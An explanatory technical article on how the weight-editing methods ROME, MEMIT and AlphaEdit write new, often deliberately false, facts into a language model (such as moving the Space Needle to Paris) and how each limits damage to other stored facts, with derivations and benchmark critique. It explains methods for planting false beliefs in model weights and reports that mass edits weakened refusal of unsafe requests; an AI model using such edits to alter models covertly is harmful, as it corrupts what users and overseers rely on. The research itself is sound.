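# How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit protect other facts when they edit a language model's weights

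## What does a weight edit change, and which other facts can it disturb?

Knowledge editing techniques change a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining it. For example, given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model predicts "Seattle". A researcher might try to edit the model so that it predicts "Paris" instead, however the question is worded, without changing any other prediction. Researchers like to test with false facts because the model assigns them a low probability before the edit, so any success has to come from the edit.

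Locate-then-edit methods identify where in the network the model stores a fact, then compute a change to one or a few weight matrices there. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changes one fact in one matrix. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) builds on MEMIT and replaces its formula for the weight change. All three include a way to protect other facts, because the model uses the same matrix for every word of every input and no part of the matrix is reserved for a single fact.

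### The edited matrix as a memory

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through its layers. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP expands the token's vector with one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result to the original size with a second matrix, the down-projection. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all edit this second matrix, W. Its input vector k is called the key, and its output Wk is called the value, which the layer adds to the token's vector. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600, so W has about ten million entries.

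The editors treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea that goes back to work by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972. In the simplest version, the matrix is the sum of vkᵀ over all pairs of key k and value v. Multiplying it by a stored key of length one returns that key's value plus every other value, each scaled by how much its own key overlaps with the one used. These extra terms vanish if the keys are all perpendicular. Classical analyses of such memories assumed random, nearly perpendicular keys, as *TANSAR* (2026) points out, but keys from a system that encodes meaning are correlated because related things get similar vectors.

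A language model's W comes from training, and we can't obtain the full set of keys and values it stores. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues assume that training left W at the least-squares solution of WK ≈ V, where the columns of K and V are all the keys and values the layer stores. The main argument for this assumption is that edits derived from it work. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still describes MEMIT the same way.

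### Why the key comes from the end of the subject's name

Meng and colleagues used an experiment called causal tracing to choose the token at which ROME reads the key. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 statements that it completes correctly, first normally, then with random noise added to the subject's tokens, and then with the same noise but with one internal state restored to its value from the normal run. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, around layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. At that token, the MLPs accounted for much more of the effect than attention did (6.6 points against 1.6).

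Edits at other tokens also generalized worse, or disturbed other facts more, than edits at the last subject token. This pattern holds on average, but some subjects fit it badly. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi".

So k*, the key for the edit, is the vector that enters W at "Needle". This vector shifts a little with context, so ROME averages it over about twenty short random texts placed before the name. Leaving out these prefixes lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1.

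The choice of token has a consequence that matters for everything that follows. In a GPT-style model each token draws only on the tokens before it. When the network reaches "Needle" in "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it has not yet processed the words about location. The key is therefore exactly the same as in "The Space Needle has a height of". *SUIT* (2025) puts the general idea compactly: the key encodes the entity, and the value encodes the relation and the attribute. (In a sentence such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", some of the relation comes before the subject, so the key can carry a trace of it.)

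### The two stages of an edit

Every edit in this family begins by finding a target value v* while the weights stay fixed. ROME replaces the MLP's output at "Needle" with a vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model predicts "Paris". The search runs for at most 20 steps, and its objective includes a KL term that penalizes changes in what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". MEMIT instead searches for a hidden state at the last of several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model), then divides the change needed to reach that state among those layers.

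Only then does the editor touch the weights. The residual r = v* − Wk* is the gap between what W returns now and what it should return, and the editor adds a matrix Δ, the update, so that

(W + Δ)k* = v*, which is the same as Δk* = r.

ROME satisfies this equality exactly, while MEMIT satisfies it approximately because it edits many facts at once. Either way, one new fact gives only one equation for the 6,400 unknowns in each of the 1,600 rows of Δ in GPT-2 XL. Infinitely many updates would therefore change the Space Needle's location to Paris equally well at this layer, but they differ in how they affect everything else.

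An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Interference is Δk

Let k be the key of some other input. The layer returns Wk before the edit and Wk + Δk after it, so the interference at the edited layer is Δk.

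For a single edit of ROME's kind, the update is the residual multiplied by a direction u in key space:

Δ = r uᵀ / (uᵀk*), and so Δk = r × (uᵀk) / (uᵀk*).

The edit also adds r, the change that turned Seattle into Paris, to the output for the other input, scaled by a ratio. The ratio is 1 for the Space Needle's own key, k*, and 0 for any key perpendicular to u, whose output stays the same. If a museum's key has a ratio of 0.2, its output changes by a fifth of r. The simplest choice of u is k*, in which case the ratio measures how much the two keys overlap. ROME changes u's direction using the covariance of keys from ordinary text.

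Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, computed the ratio that applies to ROME for every pair among 128 subjects, in GPT-J and models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. Most ratios were near zero, but a long tail of pairs overlapped a lot. Pairs overlapped less in larger models, though every layer of every model tested had some overlap. This is hard to avoid because a space of 6,400 dimensions has room for only 6,400 mutually perpendicular keys.

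The tail includes unlikely pairs such as the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, whose ratio in the first layer of GPT-J was 1.00. An edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" were just as close. ROME and MEMIT do not edit the first layer in these models, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but are little evidence of how often it happens in the layers they do edit, though they suggest that averages will hide the worst cases.

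An edit still needs some overlap between keys to work on paraphrases. A paraphrase puts the Space Needle in a different context and produces a slightly different key, so the new fact reaches it only if the two keys overlap. *TANSAR* argues that in associative memories in general, correlated keys cause both paraphrase generalization and crosstalk. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) therefore sets separate requirements for robustness (equivalent inputs should retrieve the new value) and specificity. Ideally, u would overlap with the Space Needle's keys under all its wordings and with no others, but the model's keys may not allow this.

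Even when Δk is nonzero, the model's top prediction can stay the same, because the change may be small and dozens of layers may follow the edited one. But many small changes can add up.

### Four kinds of bystander

The inputs that an edit might disturb stand in quite different relations to k*.

Other facts about the Space Needle, such as its height or what sort of structure it is, share its key, so their ratio is 1 or close to it and they receive all or nearly all of r. Whether the model still gets the height right depends on what v* changes besides the city. In bad cases the model's description of the subject itself shifts, say from a tower to something else, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. Other changes are sensible consequences of the new fact. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, their model placed it "right across from St. Peter's Basilica". Only unwanted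 changes count as interference, and for facts about the edited subject, which changes are unwanted is a matter of judgment.

Similar subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks, tend to have keys near k*, so an edit can change facts about them too. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two older editors, KE and MEND, also changed the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine. With ROME, the model still placed Millikan in astronomy, as it wrongly had before the edit.

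A new edit can also disturb earlier ones. If an edit last week changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, today's update adds its own Δk to the layer's output for the Eiffel Tower's key, and each later update does the same. Hu and colleagues write the total interference as a sum over all later edits, with each residual scaled by its ratio, so the oldest edits are exposed to the most interference. Original facts accumulate a similar sum over every edit. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J for their MEMIT paper, it held up through 10 edits but was already degrading at 32.

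General language ability is the most widely spread of the four. W processes commas, verbs and code as well as landmarks, so any nonzero Δk on common keys affects ordinary text. The damage can appear as repetitive output or as lower scores on tasks unrelated to the edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that large numbers of AlphaEdit edits made models worse at general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests.

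### Where the three protections act

| Method | Finding v* | Changing W |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Predict the new object, with a KL term on the subject | Exact fit for k*, with key covariance |
| MEMIT | Predict the new object; the published objective has no KL term | Least-squares fit for a batch of keys, with key covariance |
| AlphaEdit | As in the editor it extends | Least-squares fit confined by a projection, with extra penalties |

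ROME's KL term acts on v*, so it helps protect the other facts that share the Space Needle's key, k*. The choice of u can't protect these facts, because any exact edit satisfies Δk* = r and therefore adds the full residual r to the layer's output for k*. A constraint on Δ could spare them only by writing less of the new fact. The KL term doesn't affect u, so it can affect facts with other keys only indirectly, by changing the size or direction of r.

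Key covariance and AlphaEdit's projection both shape the weight change Δ, and so affect what the edit does to inputs with different keys. The covariance penalizes changes to the layer's output on keys that are common in ordinary text. The projection removes from Δ the directions that a sample of such keys occupies. AlphaEdit has a separate history term for earlier edits, which neither the covariance nor the projection singles out.

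A KL term, covariance and null-space projection can be combined, so it would be a mistake to compare them as alternatives. ROME uses both a KL term and covariance, and one could add a KL term to the search for v* and still project the update. A results table that includes ROME and AlphaEdit compares methods that differ in several parts. Suresh and Hariharan write that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts, and they print the ROME and MEMIT formulas without the covariance. In the original papers, both formulas include the covariance of existing keys.

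### What the benchmarks can and cannot detect

Researchers usually score an edit on three properties. Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit, generalization is success on paraphrases of that prompt, and specificity is success on prompts whose answers should not change. Most published results come from two datasets.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME paper. It has 21,919 records, each with one false fact to insert, two paraphrases, ten neighbourhood prompts and some openings for the model to continue in free text. In one record, the false fact is that Gazi University is in Glasgow rather than Ankara, and the neighbourhood prompts are about the headquarters of the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and other bodies that are in Ankara. They chose such neighbours because their keys should lie close to the subject's, where spillover is most likely.

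CounterFact scores an edit by comparing the probabilities of two answers. If the edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, efficacy and generalization measure how often the model rates "Paris" as more likely than "Seattle" on prompts about the Space Needle. Specificity measures how often "Seattle" remains more likely than "Paris" on neighbourhood prompts, which test the edited relation, here location, on similar subjects. Unedited models score below 100 on specificity, so the drop after editing matters more than the score itself. For GPT-2 XL, single ROME edits lower the average from 78.1 to 75.4. Specificity can also miss damage. If an edit made the model place Pike Place Market in Portland, the prompt would still pass as long as "Seattle" stayed more likely than "Paris". Neighbourhood prompts also don't test other facts about the Space Needle, such as its height.

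*Beyond Local Edits* (2026) tests for wider effects by perturbing the embeddings of subjects, relations or whole prompts and comparing the model before and after an edit. AlphaEdit and other editors of its type score substantially lower on this test.

The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is older and consists of questions with true answers. One question is when the Panzer 58 tank entered service. An answer counts only if it is the model's top prediction, so high efficacy is harder to achieve than on CounterFact. Each record also tests specificity with a question about a randomly chosen, unrelated fact. For the Panzer 58, that question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended.

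Meng and colleagues warned from the start that zsRE specificity is "not a sensitive measure of model damage", because a random fact is unlikely to have a key near the edited one. In their tests, plain fine-tuning on single facts cut GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score on CounterFact from 78.1 to 40.4, but its zsRE specificity only from 24.2 to 23.2. Suresh and Hariharan found that after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B, CounterFact specificity fell from 89.48 to 68.96, while zsRE specificity rose slightly, from 31.89 to 32.93. The zsRE score does drop when a model collapses. In the MEMIT paper, 10,000 successive ROME edits took GPT-J from 27.0 to 0.9. A steady zsRE score therefore rules out collapse, but an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris could also make the model place other Seattle landmarks there without affecting the score.

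## What does ROME's KL term protect?

ROME searches for a value vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris". Many vectors would do this, but some would also change the model's predictions about what the Space Needle is. The KL term defined in the ROME paper discourages those vectors by penalizing changes in the model's next-word predictions after "The Space Needle is a". Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

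### The objective

ROME chooses v* as the vector z that minimizes

L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + λ D_KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) ).

P is the unedited model's distribution over the next token, and P_z is the distribution when z replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. In the running example, the new object o* is "Paris", p is "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and p′ is "The Space Needle is a". The xⱼ are the N random prefixes, and λ is the weight of the KL term.

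The first term averages the negative log-probability of "Paris" over the prefixes. It is 4.6 when "Paris" has a probability of 1%, and 0.1 when it has a probability of 90%. The second term is zero if the predictions after "is a" stay exactly as they were. Writing Q for the new distribution, the divergence is

D_KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ_w Q(w) log( Q(w) / P(w) ),

where the sum runs over every possible next token w. Each token counts in proportion to its new probability, so the costliest change is to make a token likely that was unlikely before. Here is an example with invented numbers and only three possible words:

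| Word after "is a" | Before the edit | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| tower | 60% | 99% | 60% |
| landmark | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| campus | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| Divergence | 0 | 0.50 | 1.48 |

Both changes take 39 points away from "landmark", but the KL penalty is three times as large when those points go to "campus" as when they go to "tower". An edit can therefore shift the model toward one of its existing descriptions of the subject with a fairly small penalty, while the penalty for introducing a new description is large.

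### Moving a vector while the weights stay fixed

ROME writes z as the MLP's current output plus an offset δ, which starts at zero. It batches copies of the location prompt, one per prefix, with the single prompt "The Space Needle is a". It then runs the model, adding δ to the MLP's output at "Needle" in every prompt. On the first run δ is still zero, so ROME stores that run's predictions as the reference for the KL term.

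After each run, ROME computes the loss, and an optimizer adjusts only δ to reduce it. If δ grows beyond a fixed multiple of the original output's length, ROME scales it back. The search ends early if the loss falls to 0.05.

ROME's code compares predictions for the KL term at "Needle", although the formula implies that it should compare them at the end of the prompt. The code therefore compares predictions for the word straight after "The Space Needle", which the later words "is a" can't affect. If an edit shifts the prediction after "is a" from "tower" to "campus", the formula penalizes that shift directly, but the code penalizes it only if the edit also changes what is likely to follow the name, such as "is", "in" or a comma.

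At the start, the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. The KL term has no influence on the first step, which heads straight for "Paris", and starts to pull back on the second. For small offsets the divergence is roughly

D_KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the compared predictions are to each direction of δ. Doubling a small offset quadruples the penalty. If a direction doesn't affect those predictions at all, δ can move along it for free.

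ROME measures the divergence with the vector inserted by hand and doesn't measure it again after changing W. For a single ROME edit this makes little difference, because the new W returns exactly v* for the averaged key k*, and the key in "The Space Needle is a" should be close to that average. MEMIT only approximates its targets, so the final model can describe the subject differently than the model did with the vector inserted. Later edits can shift the description further.

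The reference also changes when someone applies edits one after another. The "unedited" model in the formula is the model just before the current edit, so at the hundredth edit it already contains the previous 99. If an earlier edit made the model describe the Space Needle as a campus, the KL term in a later edit to the Space Needle can help preserve that error.

### What the term can reach

Even as printed, the term covers only one subject, on one prompt, for one next token. "The Space Needle is a" is a sensible prompt because the answer usually names a category, and many other facts depend on the category. But the Space Needle's height, architect and opening year don't appear in the objective. The KL term protects them only to the extent that changes to v* that would alter them also alter the model's prediction of the word after "is a". The later section on facts about the edited subject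 covers how well they survive in benchmarks.

The reference is also the unedited model's own prediction, which may be wrong. Meng and colleagues print a passage in which unmodified GPT-2 XL, continuing a sentence about the footballer Ivan Gudelj, described him as a Justice League hero with special abilities. If the model also predicted "superhero" after "Ivan Gudelj is a", the printed KL term would help preserve that error.

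Some edits should change the subject's category. One test edit made the ice hockey player Marián Hossa a baseball player. The edited model should stop predicting "hockey" after "Marián Hossa is a", but the KL term as printed penalizes that change because it doesn't distinguish consequences of the new fact from damage. The two terms of the objective therefore conflict when an edit changes a person's profession or sport. They conflict much less when an edit changes a building's location.

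The KL term affects other subjects only by changing the direction and length of the residual r. A change of direction may protect them. If the KL term removes a component of r that turns towers into campuses, a museum with a ratio of 0.2 no longer receives a fifth of that component.

The effect on the length of r is less predictable. Suppose that δ has two coordinates, that predicting "Paris" requires 0.8δ₁ + 0.6δ₂ = 1, and that only δ₂ affects the predictions that the KL term compares. The shortest offset that works is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. If the KL term rules out any change in δ₂, the offset has to be (1.25, 0). Protecting the Space Needle's category therefore increases the length of the museum's total change from 0.2 to 0.25, and also alters its direction.

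Weight decay and the cap on δ also limit its length directly during the search. Weight decay penalizes the length, though the printed objective omits this term, and the cap scales δ back when it gets too long. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues cap δ at three quarters of the length of the original hidden state in GPT-J, and at three tenths in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. These limits probably do more than the KL term to keep r small for every bystander, but they don't depend on what the model predicts about the subject.

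### How strong is the term?

The ROME paper writes its objective without a coefficient on the KL term, but its appendix sets that coefficient, λ, to 100. The MEMIT paper reports a default of 0.0625 in ROME's released code for GPT-J, which is 1,600 times smaller. Weight decay is larger in the released settings, at 0.5 compared with 0.0015 in the appendix.

Taken at face value, the two coefficients give very different methods. With λ = 0.0625, change B in the table above adds only 0.09 to the loss. Raising the probability of "Paris" from 82% to 90% would offset that, so the search might well accept change B. With λ = 100, the same change would add 148. The search would never accept it, because even raising "Paris" from one in a million to certainty lowers the loss by only 13.8. To reach the stopping threshold, a loss of 0.05, the divergence can be at most 0.0005 with λ = 100, but up to 0.8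 with λ = 0.0625.

The coefficients of 100 and 0.0625 may not be on the same scale, though. By default, the KL function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, divides its result by the number of entries. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that would turn a coefficient of 100 into an effective 0.002. The MEMIT paper doesn't explain the difference, so the larger number isn't good evidence that the original ROME experiments used a much stronger constraint than the released code does. Anyone running ROME with its released GPT-J settings will be using 0.0625.

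### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The objective printed in the MEMIT paper has no KL term, but MEMIT's configuration suggests that the search still uses one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared their own editor with ROME and MEMIT in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*. They report using MEMIT's original hyperparameters on GPT-J and list a KL coefficient of 0.0625, the same as for ROME.

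*Suggestions for PMET Method on Llama* (Lut-hub, 2024), a bug report for the editing library EasyEdit, includes a log from an actual run that is consistent with this. The log shows the first steps of a MEMIT search on Llama 2 for an edit to make German the native language of Christiane Cohendy. Each line gives the loss as a sum of three unlabelled numbers. The format matches ROME's, which lists the loss for the new object, the KL term and weight decay, in that order.

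| Step | New object | KL term | Weight decay | Probability of "German" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.460 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4.399 | 0.099 | 0.033 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 3.249 | 0.231 | 0.033 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.666 | 0.240 | 0.033 | 8.0% |

The KL term starts at zero, as expected, and grows as the vector moves. If the coefficient was 0.0625, which isn't recorded in the log, the last value corresponds to a divergence of 3.84, well above the 1.48 in the campus example. The KL term could grow this much because the first term was falling much faster. The constant weight decay suggests that δ hit its length cap on the first step. If so, the cap constrained this edit more tightly than the KL term did. This is only one edit, and the log stops long before the search would normally end.

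MEMIT appears to keep the KL term, at least in these implementations. AlphaEdit takes its target values from the editor it extends, so a version built on MEMIT code that includes the KL term inherits it with the same coefficient. Comparing that version with MEMIT can't show what the KL term does, because both methods try to write the same values.

### Island, campus, video game

The ROME paper's evidence on essence drift is mostly generated text. Meng and colleagues chose four CounterFact edits, made each one with several editors, and printed generations they considered representative.

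"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compares ROME with FT+L, which fine-tunes one layer and limits how far each weight can move, but has no KL term. In one case, each method edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island, home of the Statue of Liberty, in Scotland. After FT+L, the model wrote about restaurants around the island, then called it a campus that housed the University of Edinburgh's medical school. After ROME, it placed Loch Lomond nearby and gave no sign that the island had become something else. This is weak evidence that the KL term helped, because plain fine-tuning, which also lacks the term, produced text about the Loch Ness Monster and the Highlands without mentioning a campus.

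Another edit was meant to make the model name Microsoft as the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a Sega video game. In one generation after the ROME edit, the game had become a standard for Microsoft Office, while in another a game studio under a former Microsoft employee was developing it. Meng and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning almost always lost the fact that Sonic Drift 2 was a game, and that ROME sometimes lost it too. The KL term, at whatever strength they used it, didn't reliably protect even the subject's category, which is what usually follows "is a". If their code read the predictions at the end of the subject's name, the term never compared predictions of the category word.

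The same edit went better in GPT-J, where ROME's output still mentioned a game. Meng and colleagues speculate that the larger model may keep a subject's essence better because it has more capacity to store facts. However, FT+L still showed signs of drift in GPT-J, where its output described Sonic Drift 2 as a software development product.

The ROME paper's human evaluation includes a randomly sampled passage about Marián Hossa, whom ROME had made a baseball player. GPT-2 XL wrote that he lacked a good fastball, which follows from the edit, but it also called Hossa, who is Slovak, the first African-American in the big leagues. All three raters judged this passage the most fluent and the most consistent with the new fact. They rated only those two qualities, so a change to other facts about Hossa could not lower the score.

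These examples show that essence drift can happen even with the KL term in place. They don't show how often it happens, and they can't isolate the term's effect, because ROME also differs from fine-tuning in which layer it edits, how it finds the new value and how it changes the weights. The ablations in the MEMIT paper vary the edited layers, the module type and the covariance weight, but not the KL coefficient. A direct test would repeat the same ROME edits with the KL coefficient λ set to zero and to several positive values, while holding the length of the residual r constant. Otherwise, damage from a longer residual might be mistaken for an effect of a weaker KL term.

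## How does key covariance protect stored facts in ROME and MEMIT?

The search for v* determines what the layer should return for the Space Needle. Infinitely many updates produce this output, so the editor must choose one that changes little else. ROME and MEMIT make this choice using C, the average of kkᵀ over keys they collect from ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, C is a 6,400 × 6,400 matrix. It describes how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in key space, but it doesn't list individual facts.

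### ROME's update

In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues derive the update as a least-squares problem with one equality constraint. Let the columns of K0 be n keys that the layer already stores, and the columns of V0 their values. Under the usual least-squares assumption about training, W minimizes ‖WK0 − V0‖², the total squared error over these pairs. Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

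W K0K0ᵀ = V0K0ᵀ.

The edited matrix Ŵ = W + Δ should keep the same error as small as possible while satisfying Ŵk* = v*. A Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector with one entry per output of the layer, brings the constraint into the objective:

½‖ŴK0 − V0‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*).

Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

Ŵ K0K0ᵀ = V0K0ᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation removes V0, which nobody can observe:

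Δ K0K0ᵀ = Λk*ᵀ.

K0K0ᵀ is n times C, so if C has an inverse, Δ = (1/n) Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The requirement Δk* = r then determines Λ, and n cancels:

Δ = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

ROME's update Δ has the general form r uᵀ / (uᵀk*), with u = C⁻¹k*. Multiplying C by a constant leaves Δ unchanged, so ROME protects old keys only through the direction of u and has no setting for how strongly it protects them.

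### What the inverse does

The interference for any other key k follows directly:

Δk = r × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

If C were the identity matrix, the ratio would measure the plain overlap between the two keys. Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ divides its component along each eigenvector of C by the corresponding eigenvalue. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in key space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared component of the sampled keys along its direction, so it is large where keys from ordinary text tend to have large components.

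Suppose the Space Needle's key has one component along a direction shared by almost every capitalized word and another along a direction active mainly for observation towers. An update along the first direction would also add some of r to the output for those words. C⁻¹ shrinks the first component much more than the second, so u points mostly along the rarer direction. The edit still works because the denominator scales the update so that k* receives exactly r.

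ROME averages kkᵀ without first subtracting the average key, so C is uncentred. This matters if the keys have a large part in common, because an update that overlaps with that part shifts the layer's output for every token. A centred covariance measures only how keys vary around their average, so it would miss that shift.

### The smallest average disturbance

ROME's update has a useful property: of all the updates that write the edit in full, it causes the smallest average squared disturbance over the sampled keys. For any update Δ, this average is

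(1/n) Σᵢ ‖Δkᵢ‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Now take any other update that also satisfies the constraint and write it as Δ + E. Since both updates send k* to r, the difference E must satisfy Ek* = 0. Expanding the average for Δ + E gives

tr(ΔCΔᵀ) + 2 tr(ΔCEᵀ) + tr(ECEᵀ).

For ROME's Δ, the product ΔC equals r k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), because C cancels C⁻¹. The middle term therefore contains k*ᵀEᵀ, which is zero because it is the transpose of Ek*. The last term is the average squared disturbance that E would cause on its own. It can't be negative, and if C is invertible, it is zero only when E is zero. Any other update that writes the edit in full therefore causes a larger average squared disturbance.

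The minimum itself is

‖r‖² / s, where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*.

The number s measures how unusual the edited key is compared with the sample. A more unusual key has a larger s, so editing it disturbs ordinary text less. The average of s over the sampled keys is the number of entries in a key, 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, because tr(C⁻¹C) is the trace of the identity matrix. If a subject's key is as unusual as the average token's, the average squared disturbance is ‖r‖²/6,400, so the root-mean-square disturbance is 1/80 of the length of r. A museum with a ratio of 0.2 is disturbed by sixteen times this root-mean-square value.

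This proof requires only a sample of keys whose outputs should stay unchanged, not the assumption that W is the least-squares solution for everything the layer stores. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) start from this version of the problem in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*. In their notation, ROME minimizes ‖ŴK0 − WK0‖², the change in the preserved outputs, subject to Ŵk* = v*. They call the objective preservation and the constraint memorization. This justifies the formula better than the original argument because it holds whether or not training solved a least-squares problem.

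### MEMIT's compromise

To edit many facts at once, MEMIT collects their keys in the columns of K1 and their target values in the columns of V1. The residuals are now the columns of R = V1 − WK1. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues add the new pairs to the old ones in a single least-squares problem:

minimize ‖ŴK0 − V0‖² + ‖ŴK1 − V1‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(W + Δ)(K0K0ᵀ + K1K1ᵀ) = V0K0ᵀ + V1K1ᵀ.

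Subtracting W K0K0ᵀ = V0K0ᵀ, as before, leaves

Δ(K0K0ᵀ + K1K1ᵀ) = RK1ᵀ.

The full set of stored keys is unknown, so Meng and colleagues treat ordinary text as a random sample of it and replace K0K0ᵀ with λ_C·C. The update is then

Δ = RK1ᵀ (λ_C·C + K1K1ᵀ)⁻¹.

Gupta and colleagues rewrite this problem in the same terms as ROME's:

minimize λ_C × (average ‖Δk‖² over preserved keys) + Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − vᵢ‖² over the edits.

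MEMIT's objective has the same preservation term as ROME's. It differs only in penalizing errors in the new facts instead of requiring each one to be written exactly.

For a single edit at a single layer, the two methods are even closer. Inverting the matrix in MEMIT's formula gives

Δ_MEMIT = s / (λ_C + s) × Δ_ROME.

MEMIT's update has the same direction as ROME's but writes only part of the residual r. With λ_C at 15,000, it writes half of r if s is 15,000 and 91% if s is 150,000. It disturbs the museum fact less than ROME's update does only because it also changes the Space Needle fact less.

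Gupta and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT on 1,000 CounterFact edits, restricting MEMIT to one layer and using a more stable implementation of ROME. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the scores were almost the same. Either the subjects' keys were unusual enough for MEMIT to write most of r, or writing much less than all of r was enough to change the models' answers. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT scored lower than ROME on paraphrases (91.7 against 96.7) and slightly higher on specificity (82.8 against 80.8), as one would expect if MEMIT wrote a smaller part of r.

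The compromise matters more when the keys in a batch overlap. Suppose a batch changes both the location and the height of the Space Needle, with the subject at the start of both prompts. The two edits have the same key but different target values, and no matrix can map one key to both values. MEMIT's conflict check would allow this pair because it excludes only batches that assign two objects to the same subject and relation. The least-squares solution then pulls the output toward the average of the two targets.

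Keys that are nearly the same cause a related problem. An exact solution exists, but it has to produce a large difference in output from a tiny difference in input, and the update this takes can be enormous. Gupta and colleagues ran into the problem when they extended ROME to batches. Their method, EMMET, keeps the equality constraints and has the solution

Δ = R (K1ᵀC⁻¹K1)⁻¹ K1ᵀC⁻¹.

The matrix in the first pair of brackets has one row per edit. It was often close enough to singular to make the calculation unstable, so they added 0.1 to each diagonal entry. Standard matrix algebra puts MEMIT's update in the same form, with λ_C in place of 0.1:

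Δ = R (K1ᵀC⁻¹K1 + λ_C·I)⁻¹ K1ᵀC⁻¹.

The stabilized EMMET is therefore MEMIT with a very small covariance weight, and it no longer meets its constraints exactly. Gupta and colleagues report that EMMET performs much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 edits. Their results support the idea that ROME and MEMIT belong to one family, but the researchers didn't test exact insertion at that scale.

### The covariance weight

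In the rewritten objective, each edit has a weight of one and the preserved text as a whole has a weight of λ_C, as if the layer stored λ_C typical keys. The same λ_C therefore gives much weaker protection against a large batch of edits than against a single edit. When λ_C is 15,000, the old keys outweigh a single edit by 15,000 to 1, but they outweigh a batch of 10,000 edits by only 1.5 to 1.

Meng and colleagues used these settings for MEMIT:

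| Model | Layers edited | λ_C | Wikitext samples for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 3–8 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6–10 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Meng and colleagues also varied λ_C while holding the rest of MEMIT constant. As λ_C increased, specificity and fluency rose steadily, while efficacy and generalization fell. The combined score peaked when λ_C was around 10,000. They found a similar trade-off when they compared MEMIT with ROME on small numbers of edits, where ROME generalized better but had slightly lower specificity. They attribute the better generalization to ROME's equality constraint.

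The λ_C experiment shows that the penalty as a whole preserves the model's behaviour, but not how much of the benefit comes from the covariance. Raising λ_C makes the edits smaller, and smaller edits disturb other facts less whatever their direction. For a single edit at one layer, raising λ_C changes only the size of the update, not its direction. A more direct test would replace C with the identity matrix and adjust λ_C until edits succeeded as often as they did with C. If specificity then fell, the drop would measure how much C helps by changing the update's direction.

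### Spreading the edit over several layers

MEMIT divides δ, the change needed in the hidden state at the last edited layer, among the edited layers, working upward from the lowest. In GPT-J, layer 3 gets a sixth of the change, layer 4 gets a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which gets all that is left. Each layer has its own C. Editing a layer changes the inputs to the layers above it, so MEMIT runs the model again after editing each layer to get new keys and residuals. If the covariance penalty makes layer 3 write less than its share, the later layers make up some of the difference.

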